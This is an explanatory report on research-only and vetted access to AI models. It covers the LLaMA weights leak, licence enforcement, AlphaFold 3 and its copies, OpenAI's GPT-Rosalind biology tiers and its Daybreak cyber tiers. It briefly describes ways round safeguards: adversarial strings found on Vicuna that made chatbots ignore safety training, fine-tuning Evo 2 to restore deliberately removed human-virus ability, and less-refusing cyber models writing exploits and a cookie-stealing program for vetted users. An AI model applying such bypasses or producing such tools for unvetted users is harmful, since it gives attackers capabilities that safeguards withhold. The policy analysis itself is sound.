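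The professor can train the model without meeting the AI Act's requirements, whoever funds the work. It is harder to say whether the release is also exempt. A professor who posts the weights for other academics, with no plans to make money, can plausibly claim that research is the sole purpose. That claim is weaker if the agency paid for the model because it wanted to use it, and weaker still if the professor owns part of the start-up. A regulator could then argue that the free download was the first step in a commercial activity.

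The start-up can't rely on the professor's research status. It sells the system under its own name, so it is the provider and has to meet whatever requirements apply. There may be few for an advertising detector. If the start-up adapted the model to assess job applicants from their videos, it would face the much stricter rules for high-risk systems, even if it had barely changed the weights.

Copyright may restrict the start-up less than the creators would like. If the weights contain no copies of the videos, the start-up can run the model without relying on any copyright exception. It would need Article 4 only if it copied more videos to retrain the model, and it would then have to leave out those whose creators had validly opted out, even though the professor's original training set could include them.

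## Meta's research-only LLaMA release and its leak

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, only to approved researchers and under a licence that forbade commercial use. Within about a week the weights had leaked, and anyone could download them. Meta released its last Llama models in 2025, and the public can now download far stronger models. But LLaMA is probably still the best-documented failure of a research-only licence, and the reasons it failed haven't changed.

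### Who could apply

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It argued that few researchers could study large language models because they were so expensive to train and run. The second-smallest model ran on a single data-centre chip that rented for a few dollars an hour, yet Meta reported that the model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests.

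In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited applications from academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories anywhere in the world, and said it would decide case by case. Eligibility therefore depended mainly on institutional affiliation. A company's laboratory could qualify, but an independent researcher had no obvious category to apply under.

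Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* let recipients copy, distribute and adapt the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It forbade commercial or production use, military or nuclear purposes, surveillance (including research on surveillance), and biometric processing. The same limits applied to the model's output. The licence ended automatically if a recipient broke it, and Meta could also end it at any time by giving notice.

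The licence did much less to keep the files safe. It didn't require recipients to store the weights securely, report a leak or delete their copies when the licence ended. It also didn't require progress reports, as OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners had. Meta even allowed for some onward sharing, since anyone who distributed the model had to include the licence and a copyright notice. A researcher could arguably have sent the weights to a colleague Meta hadn't vetted, if this served the researcher's own non-commercial work. Posting them publicly is much harder to justify under the licence.

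### A week from approval to BitTorrent

On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A researcher compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and found that they matched. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also send pieces of the file to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

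Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, has described what happened over the next few days. While waiting for the torrent to finish, Presser found a working download link in the files that had already arrived. It was apparently the personal link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had included it by mistake. Presser shared the link publicly, and for up to two hours anyone could download LLaMA from Meta, about 20 times faster than from the torrent. Within 90 minutes of Meta closing the link, Presser had copied all the weights to a commercial storage service that didn't charge for downloads and had changed a public download script to fetch them from there.

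Presser was partly guessing about how Meta approved people. But if each recipient did get a unique link, Meta could probably have identified the leaker. The company declined to tell The Verge where the leak came from.

Meta also asked websites to remove copies. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes an early takedown notice and reports that the head of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright complaint about Presser's repository to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Other users had copied the repository, and GitHub applied the complaint to all 403 versions. Presser had used the repository for the download script and kept the weights elsewhere, so removing it did not affect the torrent.

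Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, telling Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. If Presser is right, though, Meta had approved the leaker through that process.

Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make people less willing to release models, though Meta became more willing to do so.

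### Why the licence couldn't contain the weights

A licence's restrictions bind only the people who agree to them. Approved researchers accepted LLaMA's terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software. Meta could have taken legal action against the leaker for breaking those terms, but someone who downloaded the torrent hadn't knowingly agreed to them. The licence treated use alone as acceptance, though a court would probably hesitate to enforce that against a person who had never seen the terms.

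Meta had to rely on copyright against people who hadn't agreed to the licence, and its complaint to GitHub doesn't mention the licence. Copyright may be a weak basis for controlling weights. It protects what people create, but an automated process sets the numbers in a trained model, so it is uncertain whether American copyright covers them. Even if it does, it mainly restricts copying and distribution, and wouldn't make the licence's ban on surveillance binding on people who hadn't agreed to it.

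Winning in court wouldn't have stopped the weights from circulating either. The four models together took up 219 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone with a complete copy can share it again.

### The odds of at least one leak

It is hard to keep weights within a large group. Suppose a developer sends them to *n* people, and each leaks them with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

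If *p* is 0.1%, so that 999 out of 1,000 recipients can be trusted, the chance of a leak is about 4% with 40 recipients and 63% with 1,000. If *p* is 1%, the chance is 33% with 40 recipients, and a leak is almost certain with 1,000. To keep the risk below 5% with 1,000 recipients, the developer would have to vet applicants so well that fewer than one in 19,000 would leak, which nobody can do.

In July 2023 Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA. Approving 1% of them would have given more than 1,000 applicants access.

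The independence assumption is inaccurate because recipients' risks are correlated. Twenty colleagues who keep the weights on one shared server are closer to a single recipient than to 20. The quality of the vetting also affects every recipient's risk. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19% for the whole group, depending on how good the vetting was. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients falls from 63% to about 47%. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the risk.

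The formula also understates the risk of a leak because it leaves out other factors. Someone could break into the developer's own servers. Recipients may share the files with students and assistants, so *n* can be larger than the number of approvals. Hurried vetting of a large group would also raise *p*.

The average risk per recipient can also be misleading. If 999 recipients would never leak the weights and one certainly would, a leak will happen even though the average risk is only 0.1%. Vetting has to catch the worst applicant, which is much harder than choosing a group that is trustworthy on average.

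### What people did with LLaMA

Ten days after the leak, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, the best-known early project built on LLaMA. They further trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which they had generated with an OpenAI model. Alpaca followed instructions similarly to the OpenAI model, and the data and training cost less than $600. Stanford was the sort of applicant Meta had invited, so this work probably didn't need the leak.

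The leak did let more people work on the model. By Presser's account, early users thought LLaMA was poor until Presser found and corrected bad default settings in Meta's sample code. Academics built the chatbot Vicuna on LLaMA. Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna to find strings of near-gibberish that made chatbots ignore their safety training. Their method needed a model's weights, but some of the strings worked on commercial chatbots whose weights were private. The finding could help both attackers and companies trying to improve their defences.

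Soon after the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study exaggerated claims about AI, replied that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there didn't seem to be any documented cases apart from students cheating and websites publishing AI spam.

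In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, which Hawley's office reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI, but they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered hosted access instead. Meta should have been able to answer these questions before it shared the model with anyone.

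The senators offered little evidence of actual misuse. They reported that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which is deceptive but much less serious than organised fraud. They also noted that Stanford had taken Alpaca offline after it gave false and troubling answers, but this was a fault in the system rather than misuse. Most of the other harms in the letter were predictions, or came from other models such as Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make pornographic fakes of real women.

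The senators also tested ChatGPT and LLaMA by asking each for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA wrote the note. This shows that Meta hadn't trained LLaMA to refuse such requests, but not that any scammer had used the model.

A more serious case appeared in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the researchers described the work openly in a paper. It is unclear whether they got the model from the 2023 leak.

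The documented harm from LLaMA is small compared with what people warned about. However, nobody can log what people do with a downloaded model, or tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. The short list of known cases is reassuring about disasters, because people would have noticed them, but much less reassuring about ordinary fraud.

### From research-only to community licences

Meta dropped its research-only terms with its next model, Llama 2, less than five months after releasing LLaMA. The *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* of July 2023 let companies use the model commercially for free. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for permission, but only a handful of technology companies were that big. The licence also barred people from using Llama 2's output to improve competing language models.

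Such terms, which people in the industry call a community licence, allow most commercial use with some conditions. Meta kept adjusting its conditions. By Llama 3.2, it let developers use Llama's output to improve other models if those models' names began with "Llama". Meta also barred individuals living in the EU from using its image-handling models, although its guidance let them use the models at work for a company based outside the EU.

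Other developers have since written their own versions. Several of the terms below come from examples that the programmer Simon Willison collects on his blog (Willison, 2026). The terms for MiniMax's model come from the developer site BestHub, which is a weaker source.

| Model | Released | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | Forbidden |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Free, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
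| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | December 2025 | Free, except for companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue |
| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 2026 | Only with written permission |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Free for most; companies that sell access to models need an agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | Free for everyone |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Free for most; the largest companies need a security review before selling access |
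| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | Free for "many developers" |

MiniMax's terms are the closest to LLaMA's. They allow free use for personal research, learning and local experiments, but count even deploying a modified version as commercial use.

Most of the other licences sort users by size. Mistral's clause withdraws all rights from employees of companies above the revenue limit, so a safety researcher at a large bank apparently can't even study Devstral 2 without a separate deal, while a small company can sell products built on it. A research-only licence would do almost the reverse, allowing the researcher to study the model but not allowing the small company to sell products built on it.

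These terms can also be hard to apply. An earlier Kimi licence required large companies to display the model's name in any product it "is used for". Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether this covered using Kimi to clean training data for a different model. Such uncertainty might lead careful companies to avoid the model, but it probably wouldn't affect companies that don't read the licence closely.

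Meta has alternated between closed and open releases. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a hosted model only, according to Willison. In August it released the much smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a far larger model, but kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. It gave security and performance as reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

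### Safety or revenue

In 2023 Meta presented the non-commercial licence as a safety measure, meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". By 2026 it treated safety and licensing separately. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers extra training and tests against Meta's risk thresholds in its safety section, and mentions only commercial terms in a separate section on the licence. This division is more honest, because testing before release can stop a dangerous upload, while a licence only gives the developer grounds to complain afterwards.

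The size limits in most of the newer licences are plainly about money. A company with $20 million in revenue can afford to pay, but it is no more likely to design a weapon than one with $2 million. A large hosting company could also take the developer's customers. Moonshot lifts its restriction once the host signs an agreement. The security review for GLM-5.3 is a partial exception.

Research-only terms can still do some good, because legitimate businesses usually obey them. Presser, who willingly gave LLaMA to thousands of strangers, warned that anyone who started charging for access should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. The original LLaMA had no training to refuse harmful requests, and a company could have deployed it to millions of people. The terms improved safety by discouraging careless companies from doing this, but not by restraining malicious users. They also restrict legitimate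 users, since a small firm that builds fraud-detection tools is just as commercial as one that builds a reckless chatbot.

Research-only terms for general-purpose language models now mainly protect revenue. They are also still common for some biology models, which could do more harm and whose commercial users include the drug companies most likely to pay. A developer that believes only vetted researchers should have a model needs to keep the weights on a server or send them to so few people that it can monitor each one closely.

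## Academic access to biology models

The best-known biology model with research-only terms is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet. Universities can get the weights, but companies can't. OpenAI instead offered its own biology model to drug companies and other large customers first, and gave university laboratories a separate way to get access six months later. Both developers decide eligibility mainly by the applicant's institution.

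### AlphaFold 3, from paper to weights

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and companies may use it freely. It mostly predicted the shapes of single proteins. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA or a small molecule. Most drugs are small molecules, so AlphaFold 3 was worth much more to drug companies.

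*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. DeepMind instead offered a free website for non-commercial use only. At first it allowed ten predictions a day, and users had to choose small molecules from a short list, so nobody could use it to test a new drug candidate. The terms also forbade training similar models on the predictions.

Scientists protested within days. *Nature* normally expects authors to share the code behind a paper, and more than 1,000 people eventually signed an open letter complaining that other researchers could neither check the results nor build on them. One of the letter's organisers, the computational biologist Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had asked for the code but not received it.

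DeepMind and the journal gave different reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told *Nature*'s reporters that the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief mentioned biosecurity among the factors that can justify an exception to the code policy. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but Kohli's explanation fits the restrictions better, because keeping new drug candidates off the website directly protected Isomorphic's business.

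Less than a week after publishing AlphaFold 3, DeepMind doubled the daily limit and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 under a non-commercial licence and invited researchers to apply for the weights. Universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes and government bodies qualify, and DeepMind decides each request at its discretion. Recipients may share the weights only inside their organisation, and they may not use the model for research on behalf of a company, such as a cancer protein study that a drug company has commissioned.

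### Four months to a replacement

The paper did not include code, but it described the method in detail, and most of the training data came from a public archive of protein structures. Several teams rebuilt the model from that description.

| Model | Developer | First release | Licence | Accuracy, by the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | Apache 2.0 (code non-commercial at first) | Placed 77% of drug-like molecules correctly on a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
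| Boltz-1 | MIT researchers | November 2024 | MIT | About the same as AlphaFold 3 |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Late 2024 | Apache 2.0 | A 2026 version beat AlphaFold 3 on several tests at the same model size |

The Apache and MIT licences both allow commercial use. Boltz-1 came out six days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's weights, so drug companies that couldn't apply for the original could download a free equivalent. *Runs N' Poses*, a 2025 benchmark, compared AlphaFold 3 with its three copies and found that all four became much less accurate on molecules unlike those in their training data.

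By 2026 this level of structure prediction was freely available, but the best models were private again. Boltz-2, released in June 2025 under the same open terms as Boltz-1, also estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target. In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a drug-design system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test, but kept it private. Chai Discovery had made Chai-1 freely available but limited its antibody-design model, Chai-2, to selected partners.

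DeepMind's research-only licence excluded drug companies, which had the most money and the strongest reason to pay for a substitute. These companies joined the consortium behind OpenFold3, which appeared in October 2025 as another open version of AlphaFold 3. A research-only licence can still be worthwhile if a few months' lead is valuable, as it may be in drug discovery. DeepMind's lead also meant that academics couldn't properly test a major result in their own field for six months.

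The same line between academic and commercial users would have been useless as a safety measure, because it turned away drug companies while admitting any university in the world that DeepMind approved. Anyone can now get the copies without applying. DeepMind nevertheless took a similar approach with AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. It offered the model online for non-commercial research in June 2025 and released the weights on non-commercial terms in January 2026.

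### OpenAI's routes to less restricted biology

OpenAI's restrictions have more to do with safety. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company added stronger safeguards in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology under its own risk rules. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that these safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing legitimate work, and describes a version with fewer refusals for approved users. These users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the system still blocks help with weapons, and OpenAI monitors for abuse.

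That programme is for "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI". The company considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use, but it doesn't publish a threshold for either. Institutions request an application from their OpenAI account representative, so a laboratory that isn't already a customer has no representative to ask.

OpenAI has since added two larger schemes. One gives vetted organisations access to its general-purpose models for biology work. The other, which has two tiers, covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models trained for life sciences research.

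| Route | Model | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Special access programme | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Selected institutions with service agreements |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | General-purpose models | Organisations with a biology research purpose that fits their mission |
| Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5 with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement |
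| Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a smaller group | The same organisations, after further review |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two Rosalind tiers. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research is for frontier work. A laboratory approved for Discovery has to apply again to use Research.

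The general-purpose route requires the most explicit promises. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. They may use the models only for the activities in their approved application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. They also make declarations about their misconduct policies, their insider-risk controls and a named person who oversees access.

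Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, the same deadline that the US gain-of-function policy sets for dangerous experiments. But the published terms do not separately require them to report when the model itself shows an unexpected and dangerous ability.

### Vetting instead of refusals

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), the company trained this model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries" and treats trusted access, which limits use to approved customers, as the primary safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But it lacks the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on OpenAI's more widely available models. OpenAI instead uses classifiers, account-level warning signs and, in some cases, specialist review to find misuse,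 and can then restrict or revoke access.

Revoking a customer's access can't take back information the model has already provided. A dishonest employee at an approved company could therefore get something useful before anyone noticed, and the company's approval would already cover them. OpenAI requires customers to limit access to people who need it, remove those who no longer do, and maintain insider-risk controls. In practice, the customer vets the individual scientists, much as a university's biosafety committee vouches for the people who order DNA.

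Approved users may benefit mainly from the removal of refusals rather than from a much more capable model. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the June version scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, and 21.6% in genomics, against 20.4%. The gap was wider on troubleshooting real laboratory work, at 63.2% to 55.8%. OpenAI also found that the specialised model scored below GPT-5.5 on one of its safety tests, which covered problems in virology experiments.

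These results make the arrangement less alarming than "trained not to refuse" might sound, but they apply to the June model. On 30 October, OpenAI published a system card addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 with new tests, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells. Customers approved for the strongest tier can now use a stronger model than the one tested in June.

### Who needs a contract

The first GPT-Rosalind customers were American. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the equipment maker Thermo Fisher Scientific and the non-profit Allen Institute. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) described the 16 April launch as a preview for "select enterprise customers". OpenAI opened applications to organisations worldwide in June. In September it ended the preview and announced prices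 that took effect in October.

Academics could get access in a few ways before they had their own scheme. In May, OpenAI offered sponsored access to teams working on defences against epidemics and biological attacks, including academic and non-profit ones. On 15 October, it launched sponsored access for eligible university laboratories, announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. GPT-2 and LLaMA had been released to academics first, and to businesses later or not at all.

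Almost all of these forms of research access require a commercial contract. Companies need an Enterprise or Business agreement, and an owner or administrator must acknowledge the pricing before activation. Even the sponsored academic scheme uses OpenAI's Business product. OpenAI's standard services agreement covers applicants for the general-purpose biology route who have never signed an agreement with the company.

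OpenAI has good reason to insist on a contract, because it provides a legally responsible counterpart, which matters when the company has switched off some technical protections. An inaccurate answer on OpenAI's general biology form is a material breach, and customers must cover third-party claims if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. But a contract doesn't have to involve a sale. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners signed a strict agreement about use, transfer and publication without becoming customers. The special access programme requires an existing service agreement, which selects for institutions that have already bought something, and a past purchase is poor evidence of a good biosafety committee.

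"Commercial use" means something different for GPT-Rosalind than for AlphaFold 3. Moderna may use GPT-Rosalind to develop and sell a vaccine, but OpenAI's terms restrict resale, so no customer may put the model inside a product for outside users. This restriction also helps with safety, because a customer that offered the model through its own app would give access to people OpenAI had not checked.

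The people left out have little in common except the lack of a suitable institution. An independent biologist can't apply alone, since every route requires an organisation. A start-up of four people might be able to apply, but it would have trouble showing separate duties for privileged staff and a named lead for insider threats. OpenAI asked for these kinds of controls in *Request access*, the form for the Rosalind preview, along with enterprise-grade security and a government ID check on the person applying. A small company can easily pass the ID check, but the other criteria fit a large company.

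The academic scheme covers only laboratories at US universities, so a professor in São Paulo would need a university with its own agreement, or a project that fits the biodefence programme, which is open worldwide. Approval applies to a single laboratory rather than the whole university, and outside collaborators can't use the login, so two groups at different universities who work on the same protein may each have to apply. The scheme also excludes API access, so laboratories that join through it can't use an API to connect the model to their own software.

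OpenAI gives rejected applicants few rights. It may suspend access or add conditions at its sole discretion, and its help page tells unsuccessful applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice. Europe's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers stronger rights, but few biologists would want to wait 80 working days for a model that may be out of date by then. Giving applicants a short written reason and having a second reviewer check the decision would take much less time.

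### Discounts for scientists at other companies

Anthropic and Google also have programmes for scientists, but the public ones mostly concern price and products. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, a newsletter about AI in science, describes a Claude plan that Anthropic opened in August for up to 10,000 lab heads at non-profit research institutions. Standard seats are free, premium seats cost $15 a month, and industry researchers can't join. Google released Co-Scientist, a research product, the same month.

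OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers a similar discount, with three free subscriptions for up to a year for faculty members and postdoctoral researchers who have published in their field in the past three years. A publication record is a reasonable test for a free subscription, because a mistake costs the company only some money, but it would be a weak basis for reducing refusals.

The closest equivalent at Anthropic is an exemption for vetted customers with legitimate dual-use work. When the company introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, its plan allowed these customers to bypass some of the filters. Anthropic has published much less than OpenAI about how a biologist would qualify. Google's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome instead separate commercial from non-commercial users.

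### Proposals for managed access

Each of these schemes is one company's policy for its own models. Many biological design tools come from university groups that post the weights online and have no staff to vet users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a common approach for such developers. According to NTI, which published the framework, it would restrict only the tools that add to biosecurity risk and give only validated users access to them. The blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains that access would become stricter as a tool's risk rises. NTI also wants security features that users can't easily remove.

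The framework draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, so it reflects informed opinion more than measurement. A month after publication, NTI still planned to define the risk tiers and build a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice. Without the tiers, a developer can't tell whether a given tool should be restricted.

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological tools for their potential misuse and put 13 in the highest category. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download them. The ratings rely on expert judgment about what a tool could contribute to misuse, and nobody has shown that an attacker used any of these tools.

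Laboratory evidence is starting to appear, though it also comes from legitimate research. In 2025, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. A Microsoft-led team used protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins and found that many of the new versions got past the screening software DNA suppliers used. The team didn't make the toxins, so it couldn't say how many would have been poisonous. In a small working example of managed access, it kept its most sensitive data and code off the internet, and a non-profit biosecurity organisation reviews requests for them.

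Other proposals would control training data instead of models. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data. One scheme would sort pathogen data into five levels according to how much a model could learn from each type, with stricter technical protections at higher levels. Most biological data would stay open. Approved scientists could train models on the restricted data in the trusted research environments proposed for sensitive pathogen data.

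University groups rarely have the money to host models. NTI's slide deck *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* suggests that government funders such as NIH support shared platforms for design tools. It also asks publishers to allow options between fully open and fully closed release. A journal with such a policy could have required DeepMind to let independent scientists test AlphaFold 3 from the day the paper came out, without requiring DeepMind to give the model to Isomorphic's competitors.

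CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, plans to tier access to its pandemic-preparedness platform by how easily someone could misuse each tool or dataset. The platform's users include researchers, health officials and vaccine makers around the world. If the strictest tier required a security department like an American university's, the platform would shut out users in many of the countries where outbreaks start. NTI's slides describe the same tension between biosecurity and fair access as manageable with some effort.

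### Small models and easy copies

Managed access may burden honest scientists while barely delaying anyone else if a determined group can quickly rebuild a restricted tool. AlphaFold 3 has a few hundred million parameters, well over a hundred times fewer than the largest LLaMA, and a start-up matched it four months after its paper appeared.

However, AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to copy. The paper described the method, the data were public, and thousands of scientists and companies wanted a version they could use freely. Fewer people would try to rebuild a tool that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity, and those able to do it might agree not to publish the weights. If the training data came from restricted experiments, outsiders couldn't reproduce the tool from the paper alone. A delay also has some value if DNA suppliers use the time to improve their screening.

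Some biological models are also large. The largest version of Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released openly in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and took about 2,000 advanced chips to train. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be poor at designing them. Another team then fine-tuned a copy on 110 viruses that infect people and recovered some of the missing ability. That team did not have to pay for the original training because the weights were free to download. If the weights had stayed on a server, the host could have prevented the fine-tuning by refusing to allow it.

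The reply is therefore strong for future tools that pose a specific danger and depend on a large model or secret data, but weak for tools that are already online or whose training method and data are both public. Under a scheme that covered every tool, most of the effort would go into vetting people for files they could get elsewhere.

General-purpose models make it harder to decide which tools belong in a restricted tier. In June, OpenAI found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it reserves for vetted organisations, performed well below a simple free program at designing DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins. On 24 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding to five targets. These were ordinary research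 tasks, and binding to a target doesn't make a protein dangerous. But a rule that covers only specialised biology software would miss a chatbot that can do the same work, and a biologist refused access to a managed platform could use the chatbot instead.

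## OpenAI's verified access for cybersecurity work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Through this programme, people who prove their identity can get models that refuse fewer cybersecurity questions. Individuals can apply without an employer to vouch for them, whereas OpenAI offers its less restricted biology models only to organisations. In August, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and individuals can now apply only for Blue, the less permissive tier.

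### From an identity check to separate models

The programme started alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours or days. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its automated monitors could hinder honest engineers. People who verified their identity would be hindered less, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI wanted to move quickly because it expected other companies to release models with similar skills soon, including some with downloadable weights.

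On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also analyse compiled software without the source code, which helps people who study malware. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it limited the new model to customers willing to go through more checks. It promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic had just given its own strongest cyber model only to partners it chose.

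OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, at first only to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive, not more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the models' responses to the same requests. One request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused a user with ordinary access but wrote the exploit for one with trusted access. Asked next to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused even the trusted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the job and tested it on a local server.

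OpenAI introduced the current tiers and GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August. A few days earlier, it had delayed its next model, Astra, because safety tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The two tiers, Blue and Red, removed different kinds of refusal. Filters outside the model block some requests, and the model's training also makes it refuse some. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, while Red gave access to models trained to refuse less.

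OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore barely helped with these requests, although the React example suggests that it helps with more ordinary tasks.

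One of OpenAI's August examples was a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request. A security tester might need the program to show a client what a thief could take, but a thief could use it too. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards would still block credential theft for trusted users. Under Red, safety depends much more on whether OpenAI has approved the right customers.

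### The tiers on 30 November 2026

OpenAI changes the terms often. These are the main ones as they stood on 30 November.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application needed | Adults and organisations, including governments | Organisations only |
| Intended work | Secure coding, code review and patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
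| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard refusals | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, with an exception for Blue users in organisations that have Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
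| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval for this model |
| Main checks | None specific to cybersecurity | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a hardware key; for organisations, business verification and a review | Business verification, separate approval and single sign-on |

Red customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can keep using it for now, but OpenAI will remove it from the API in February 2027.

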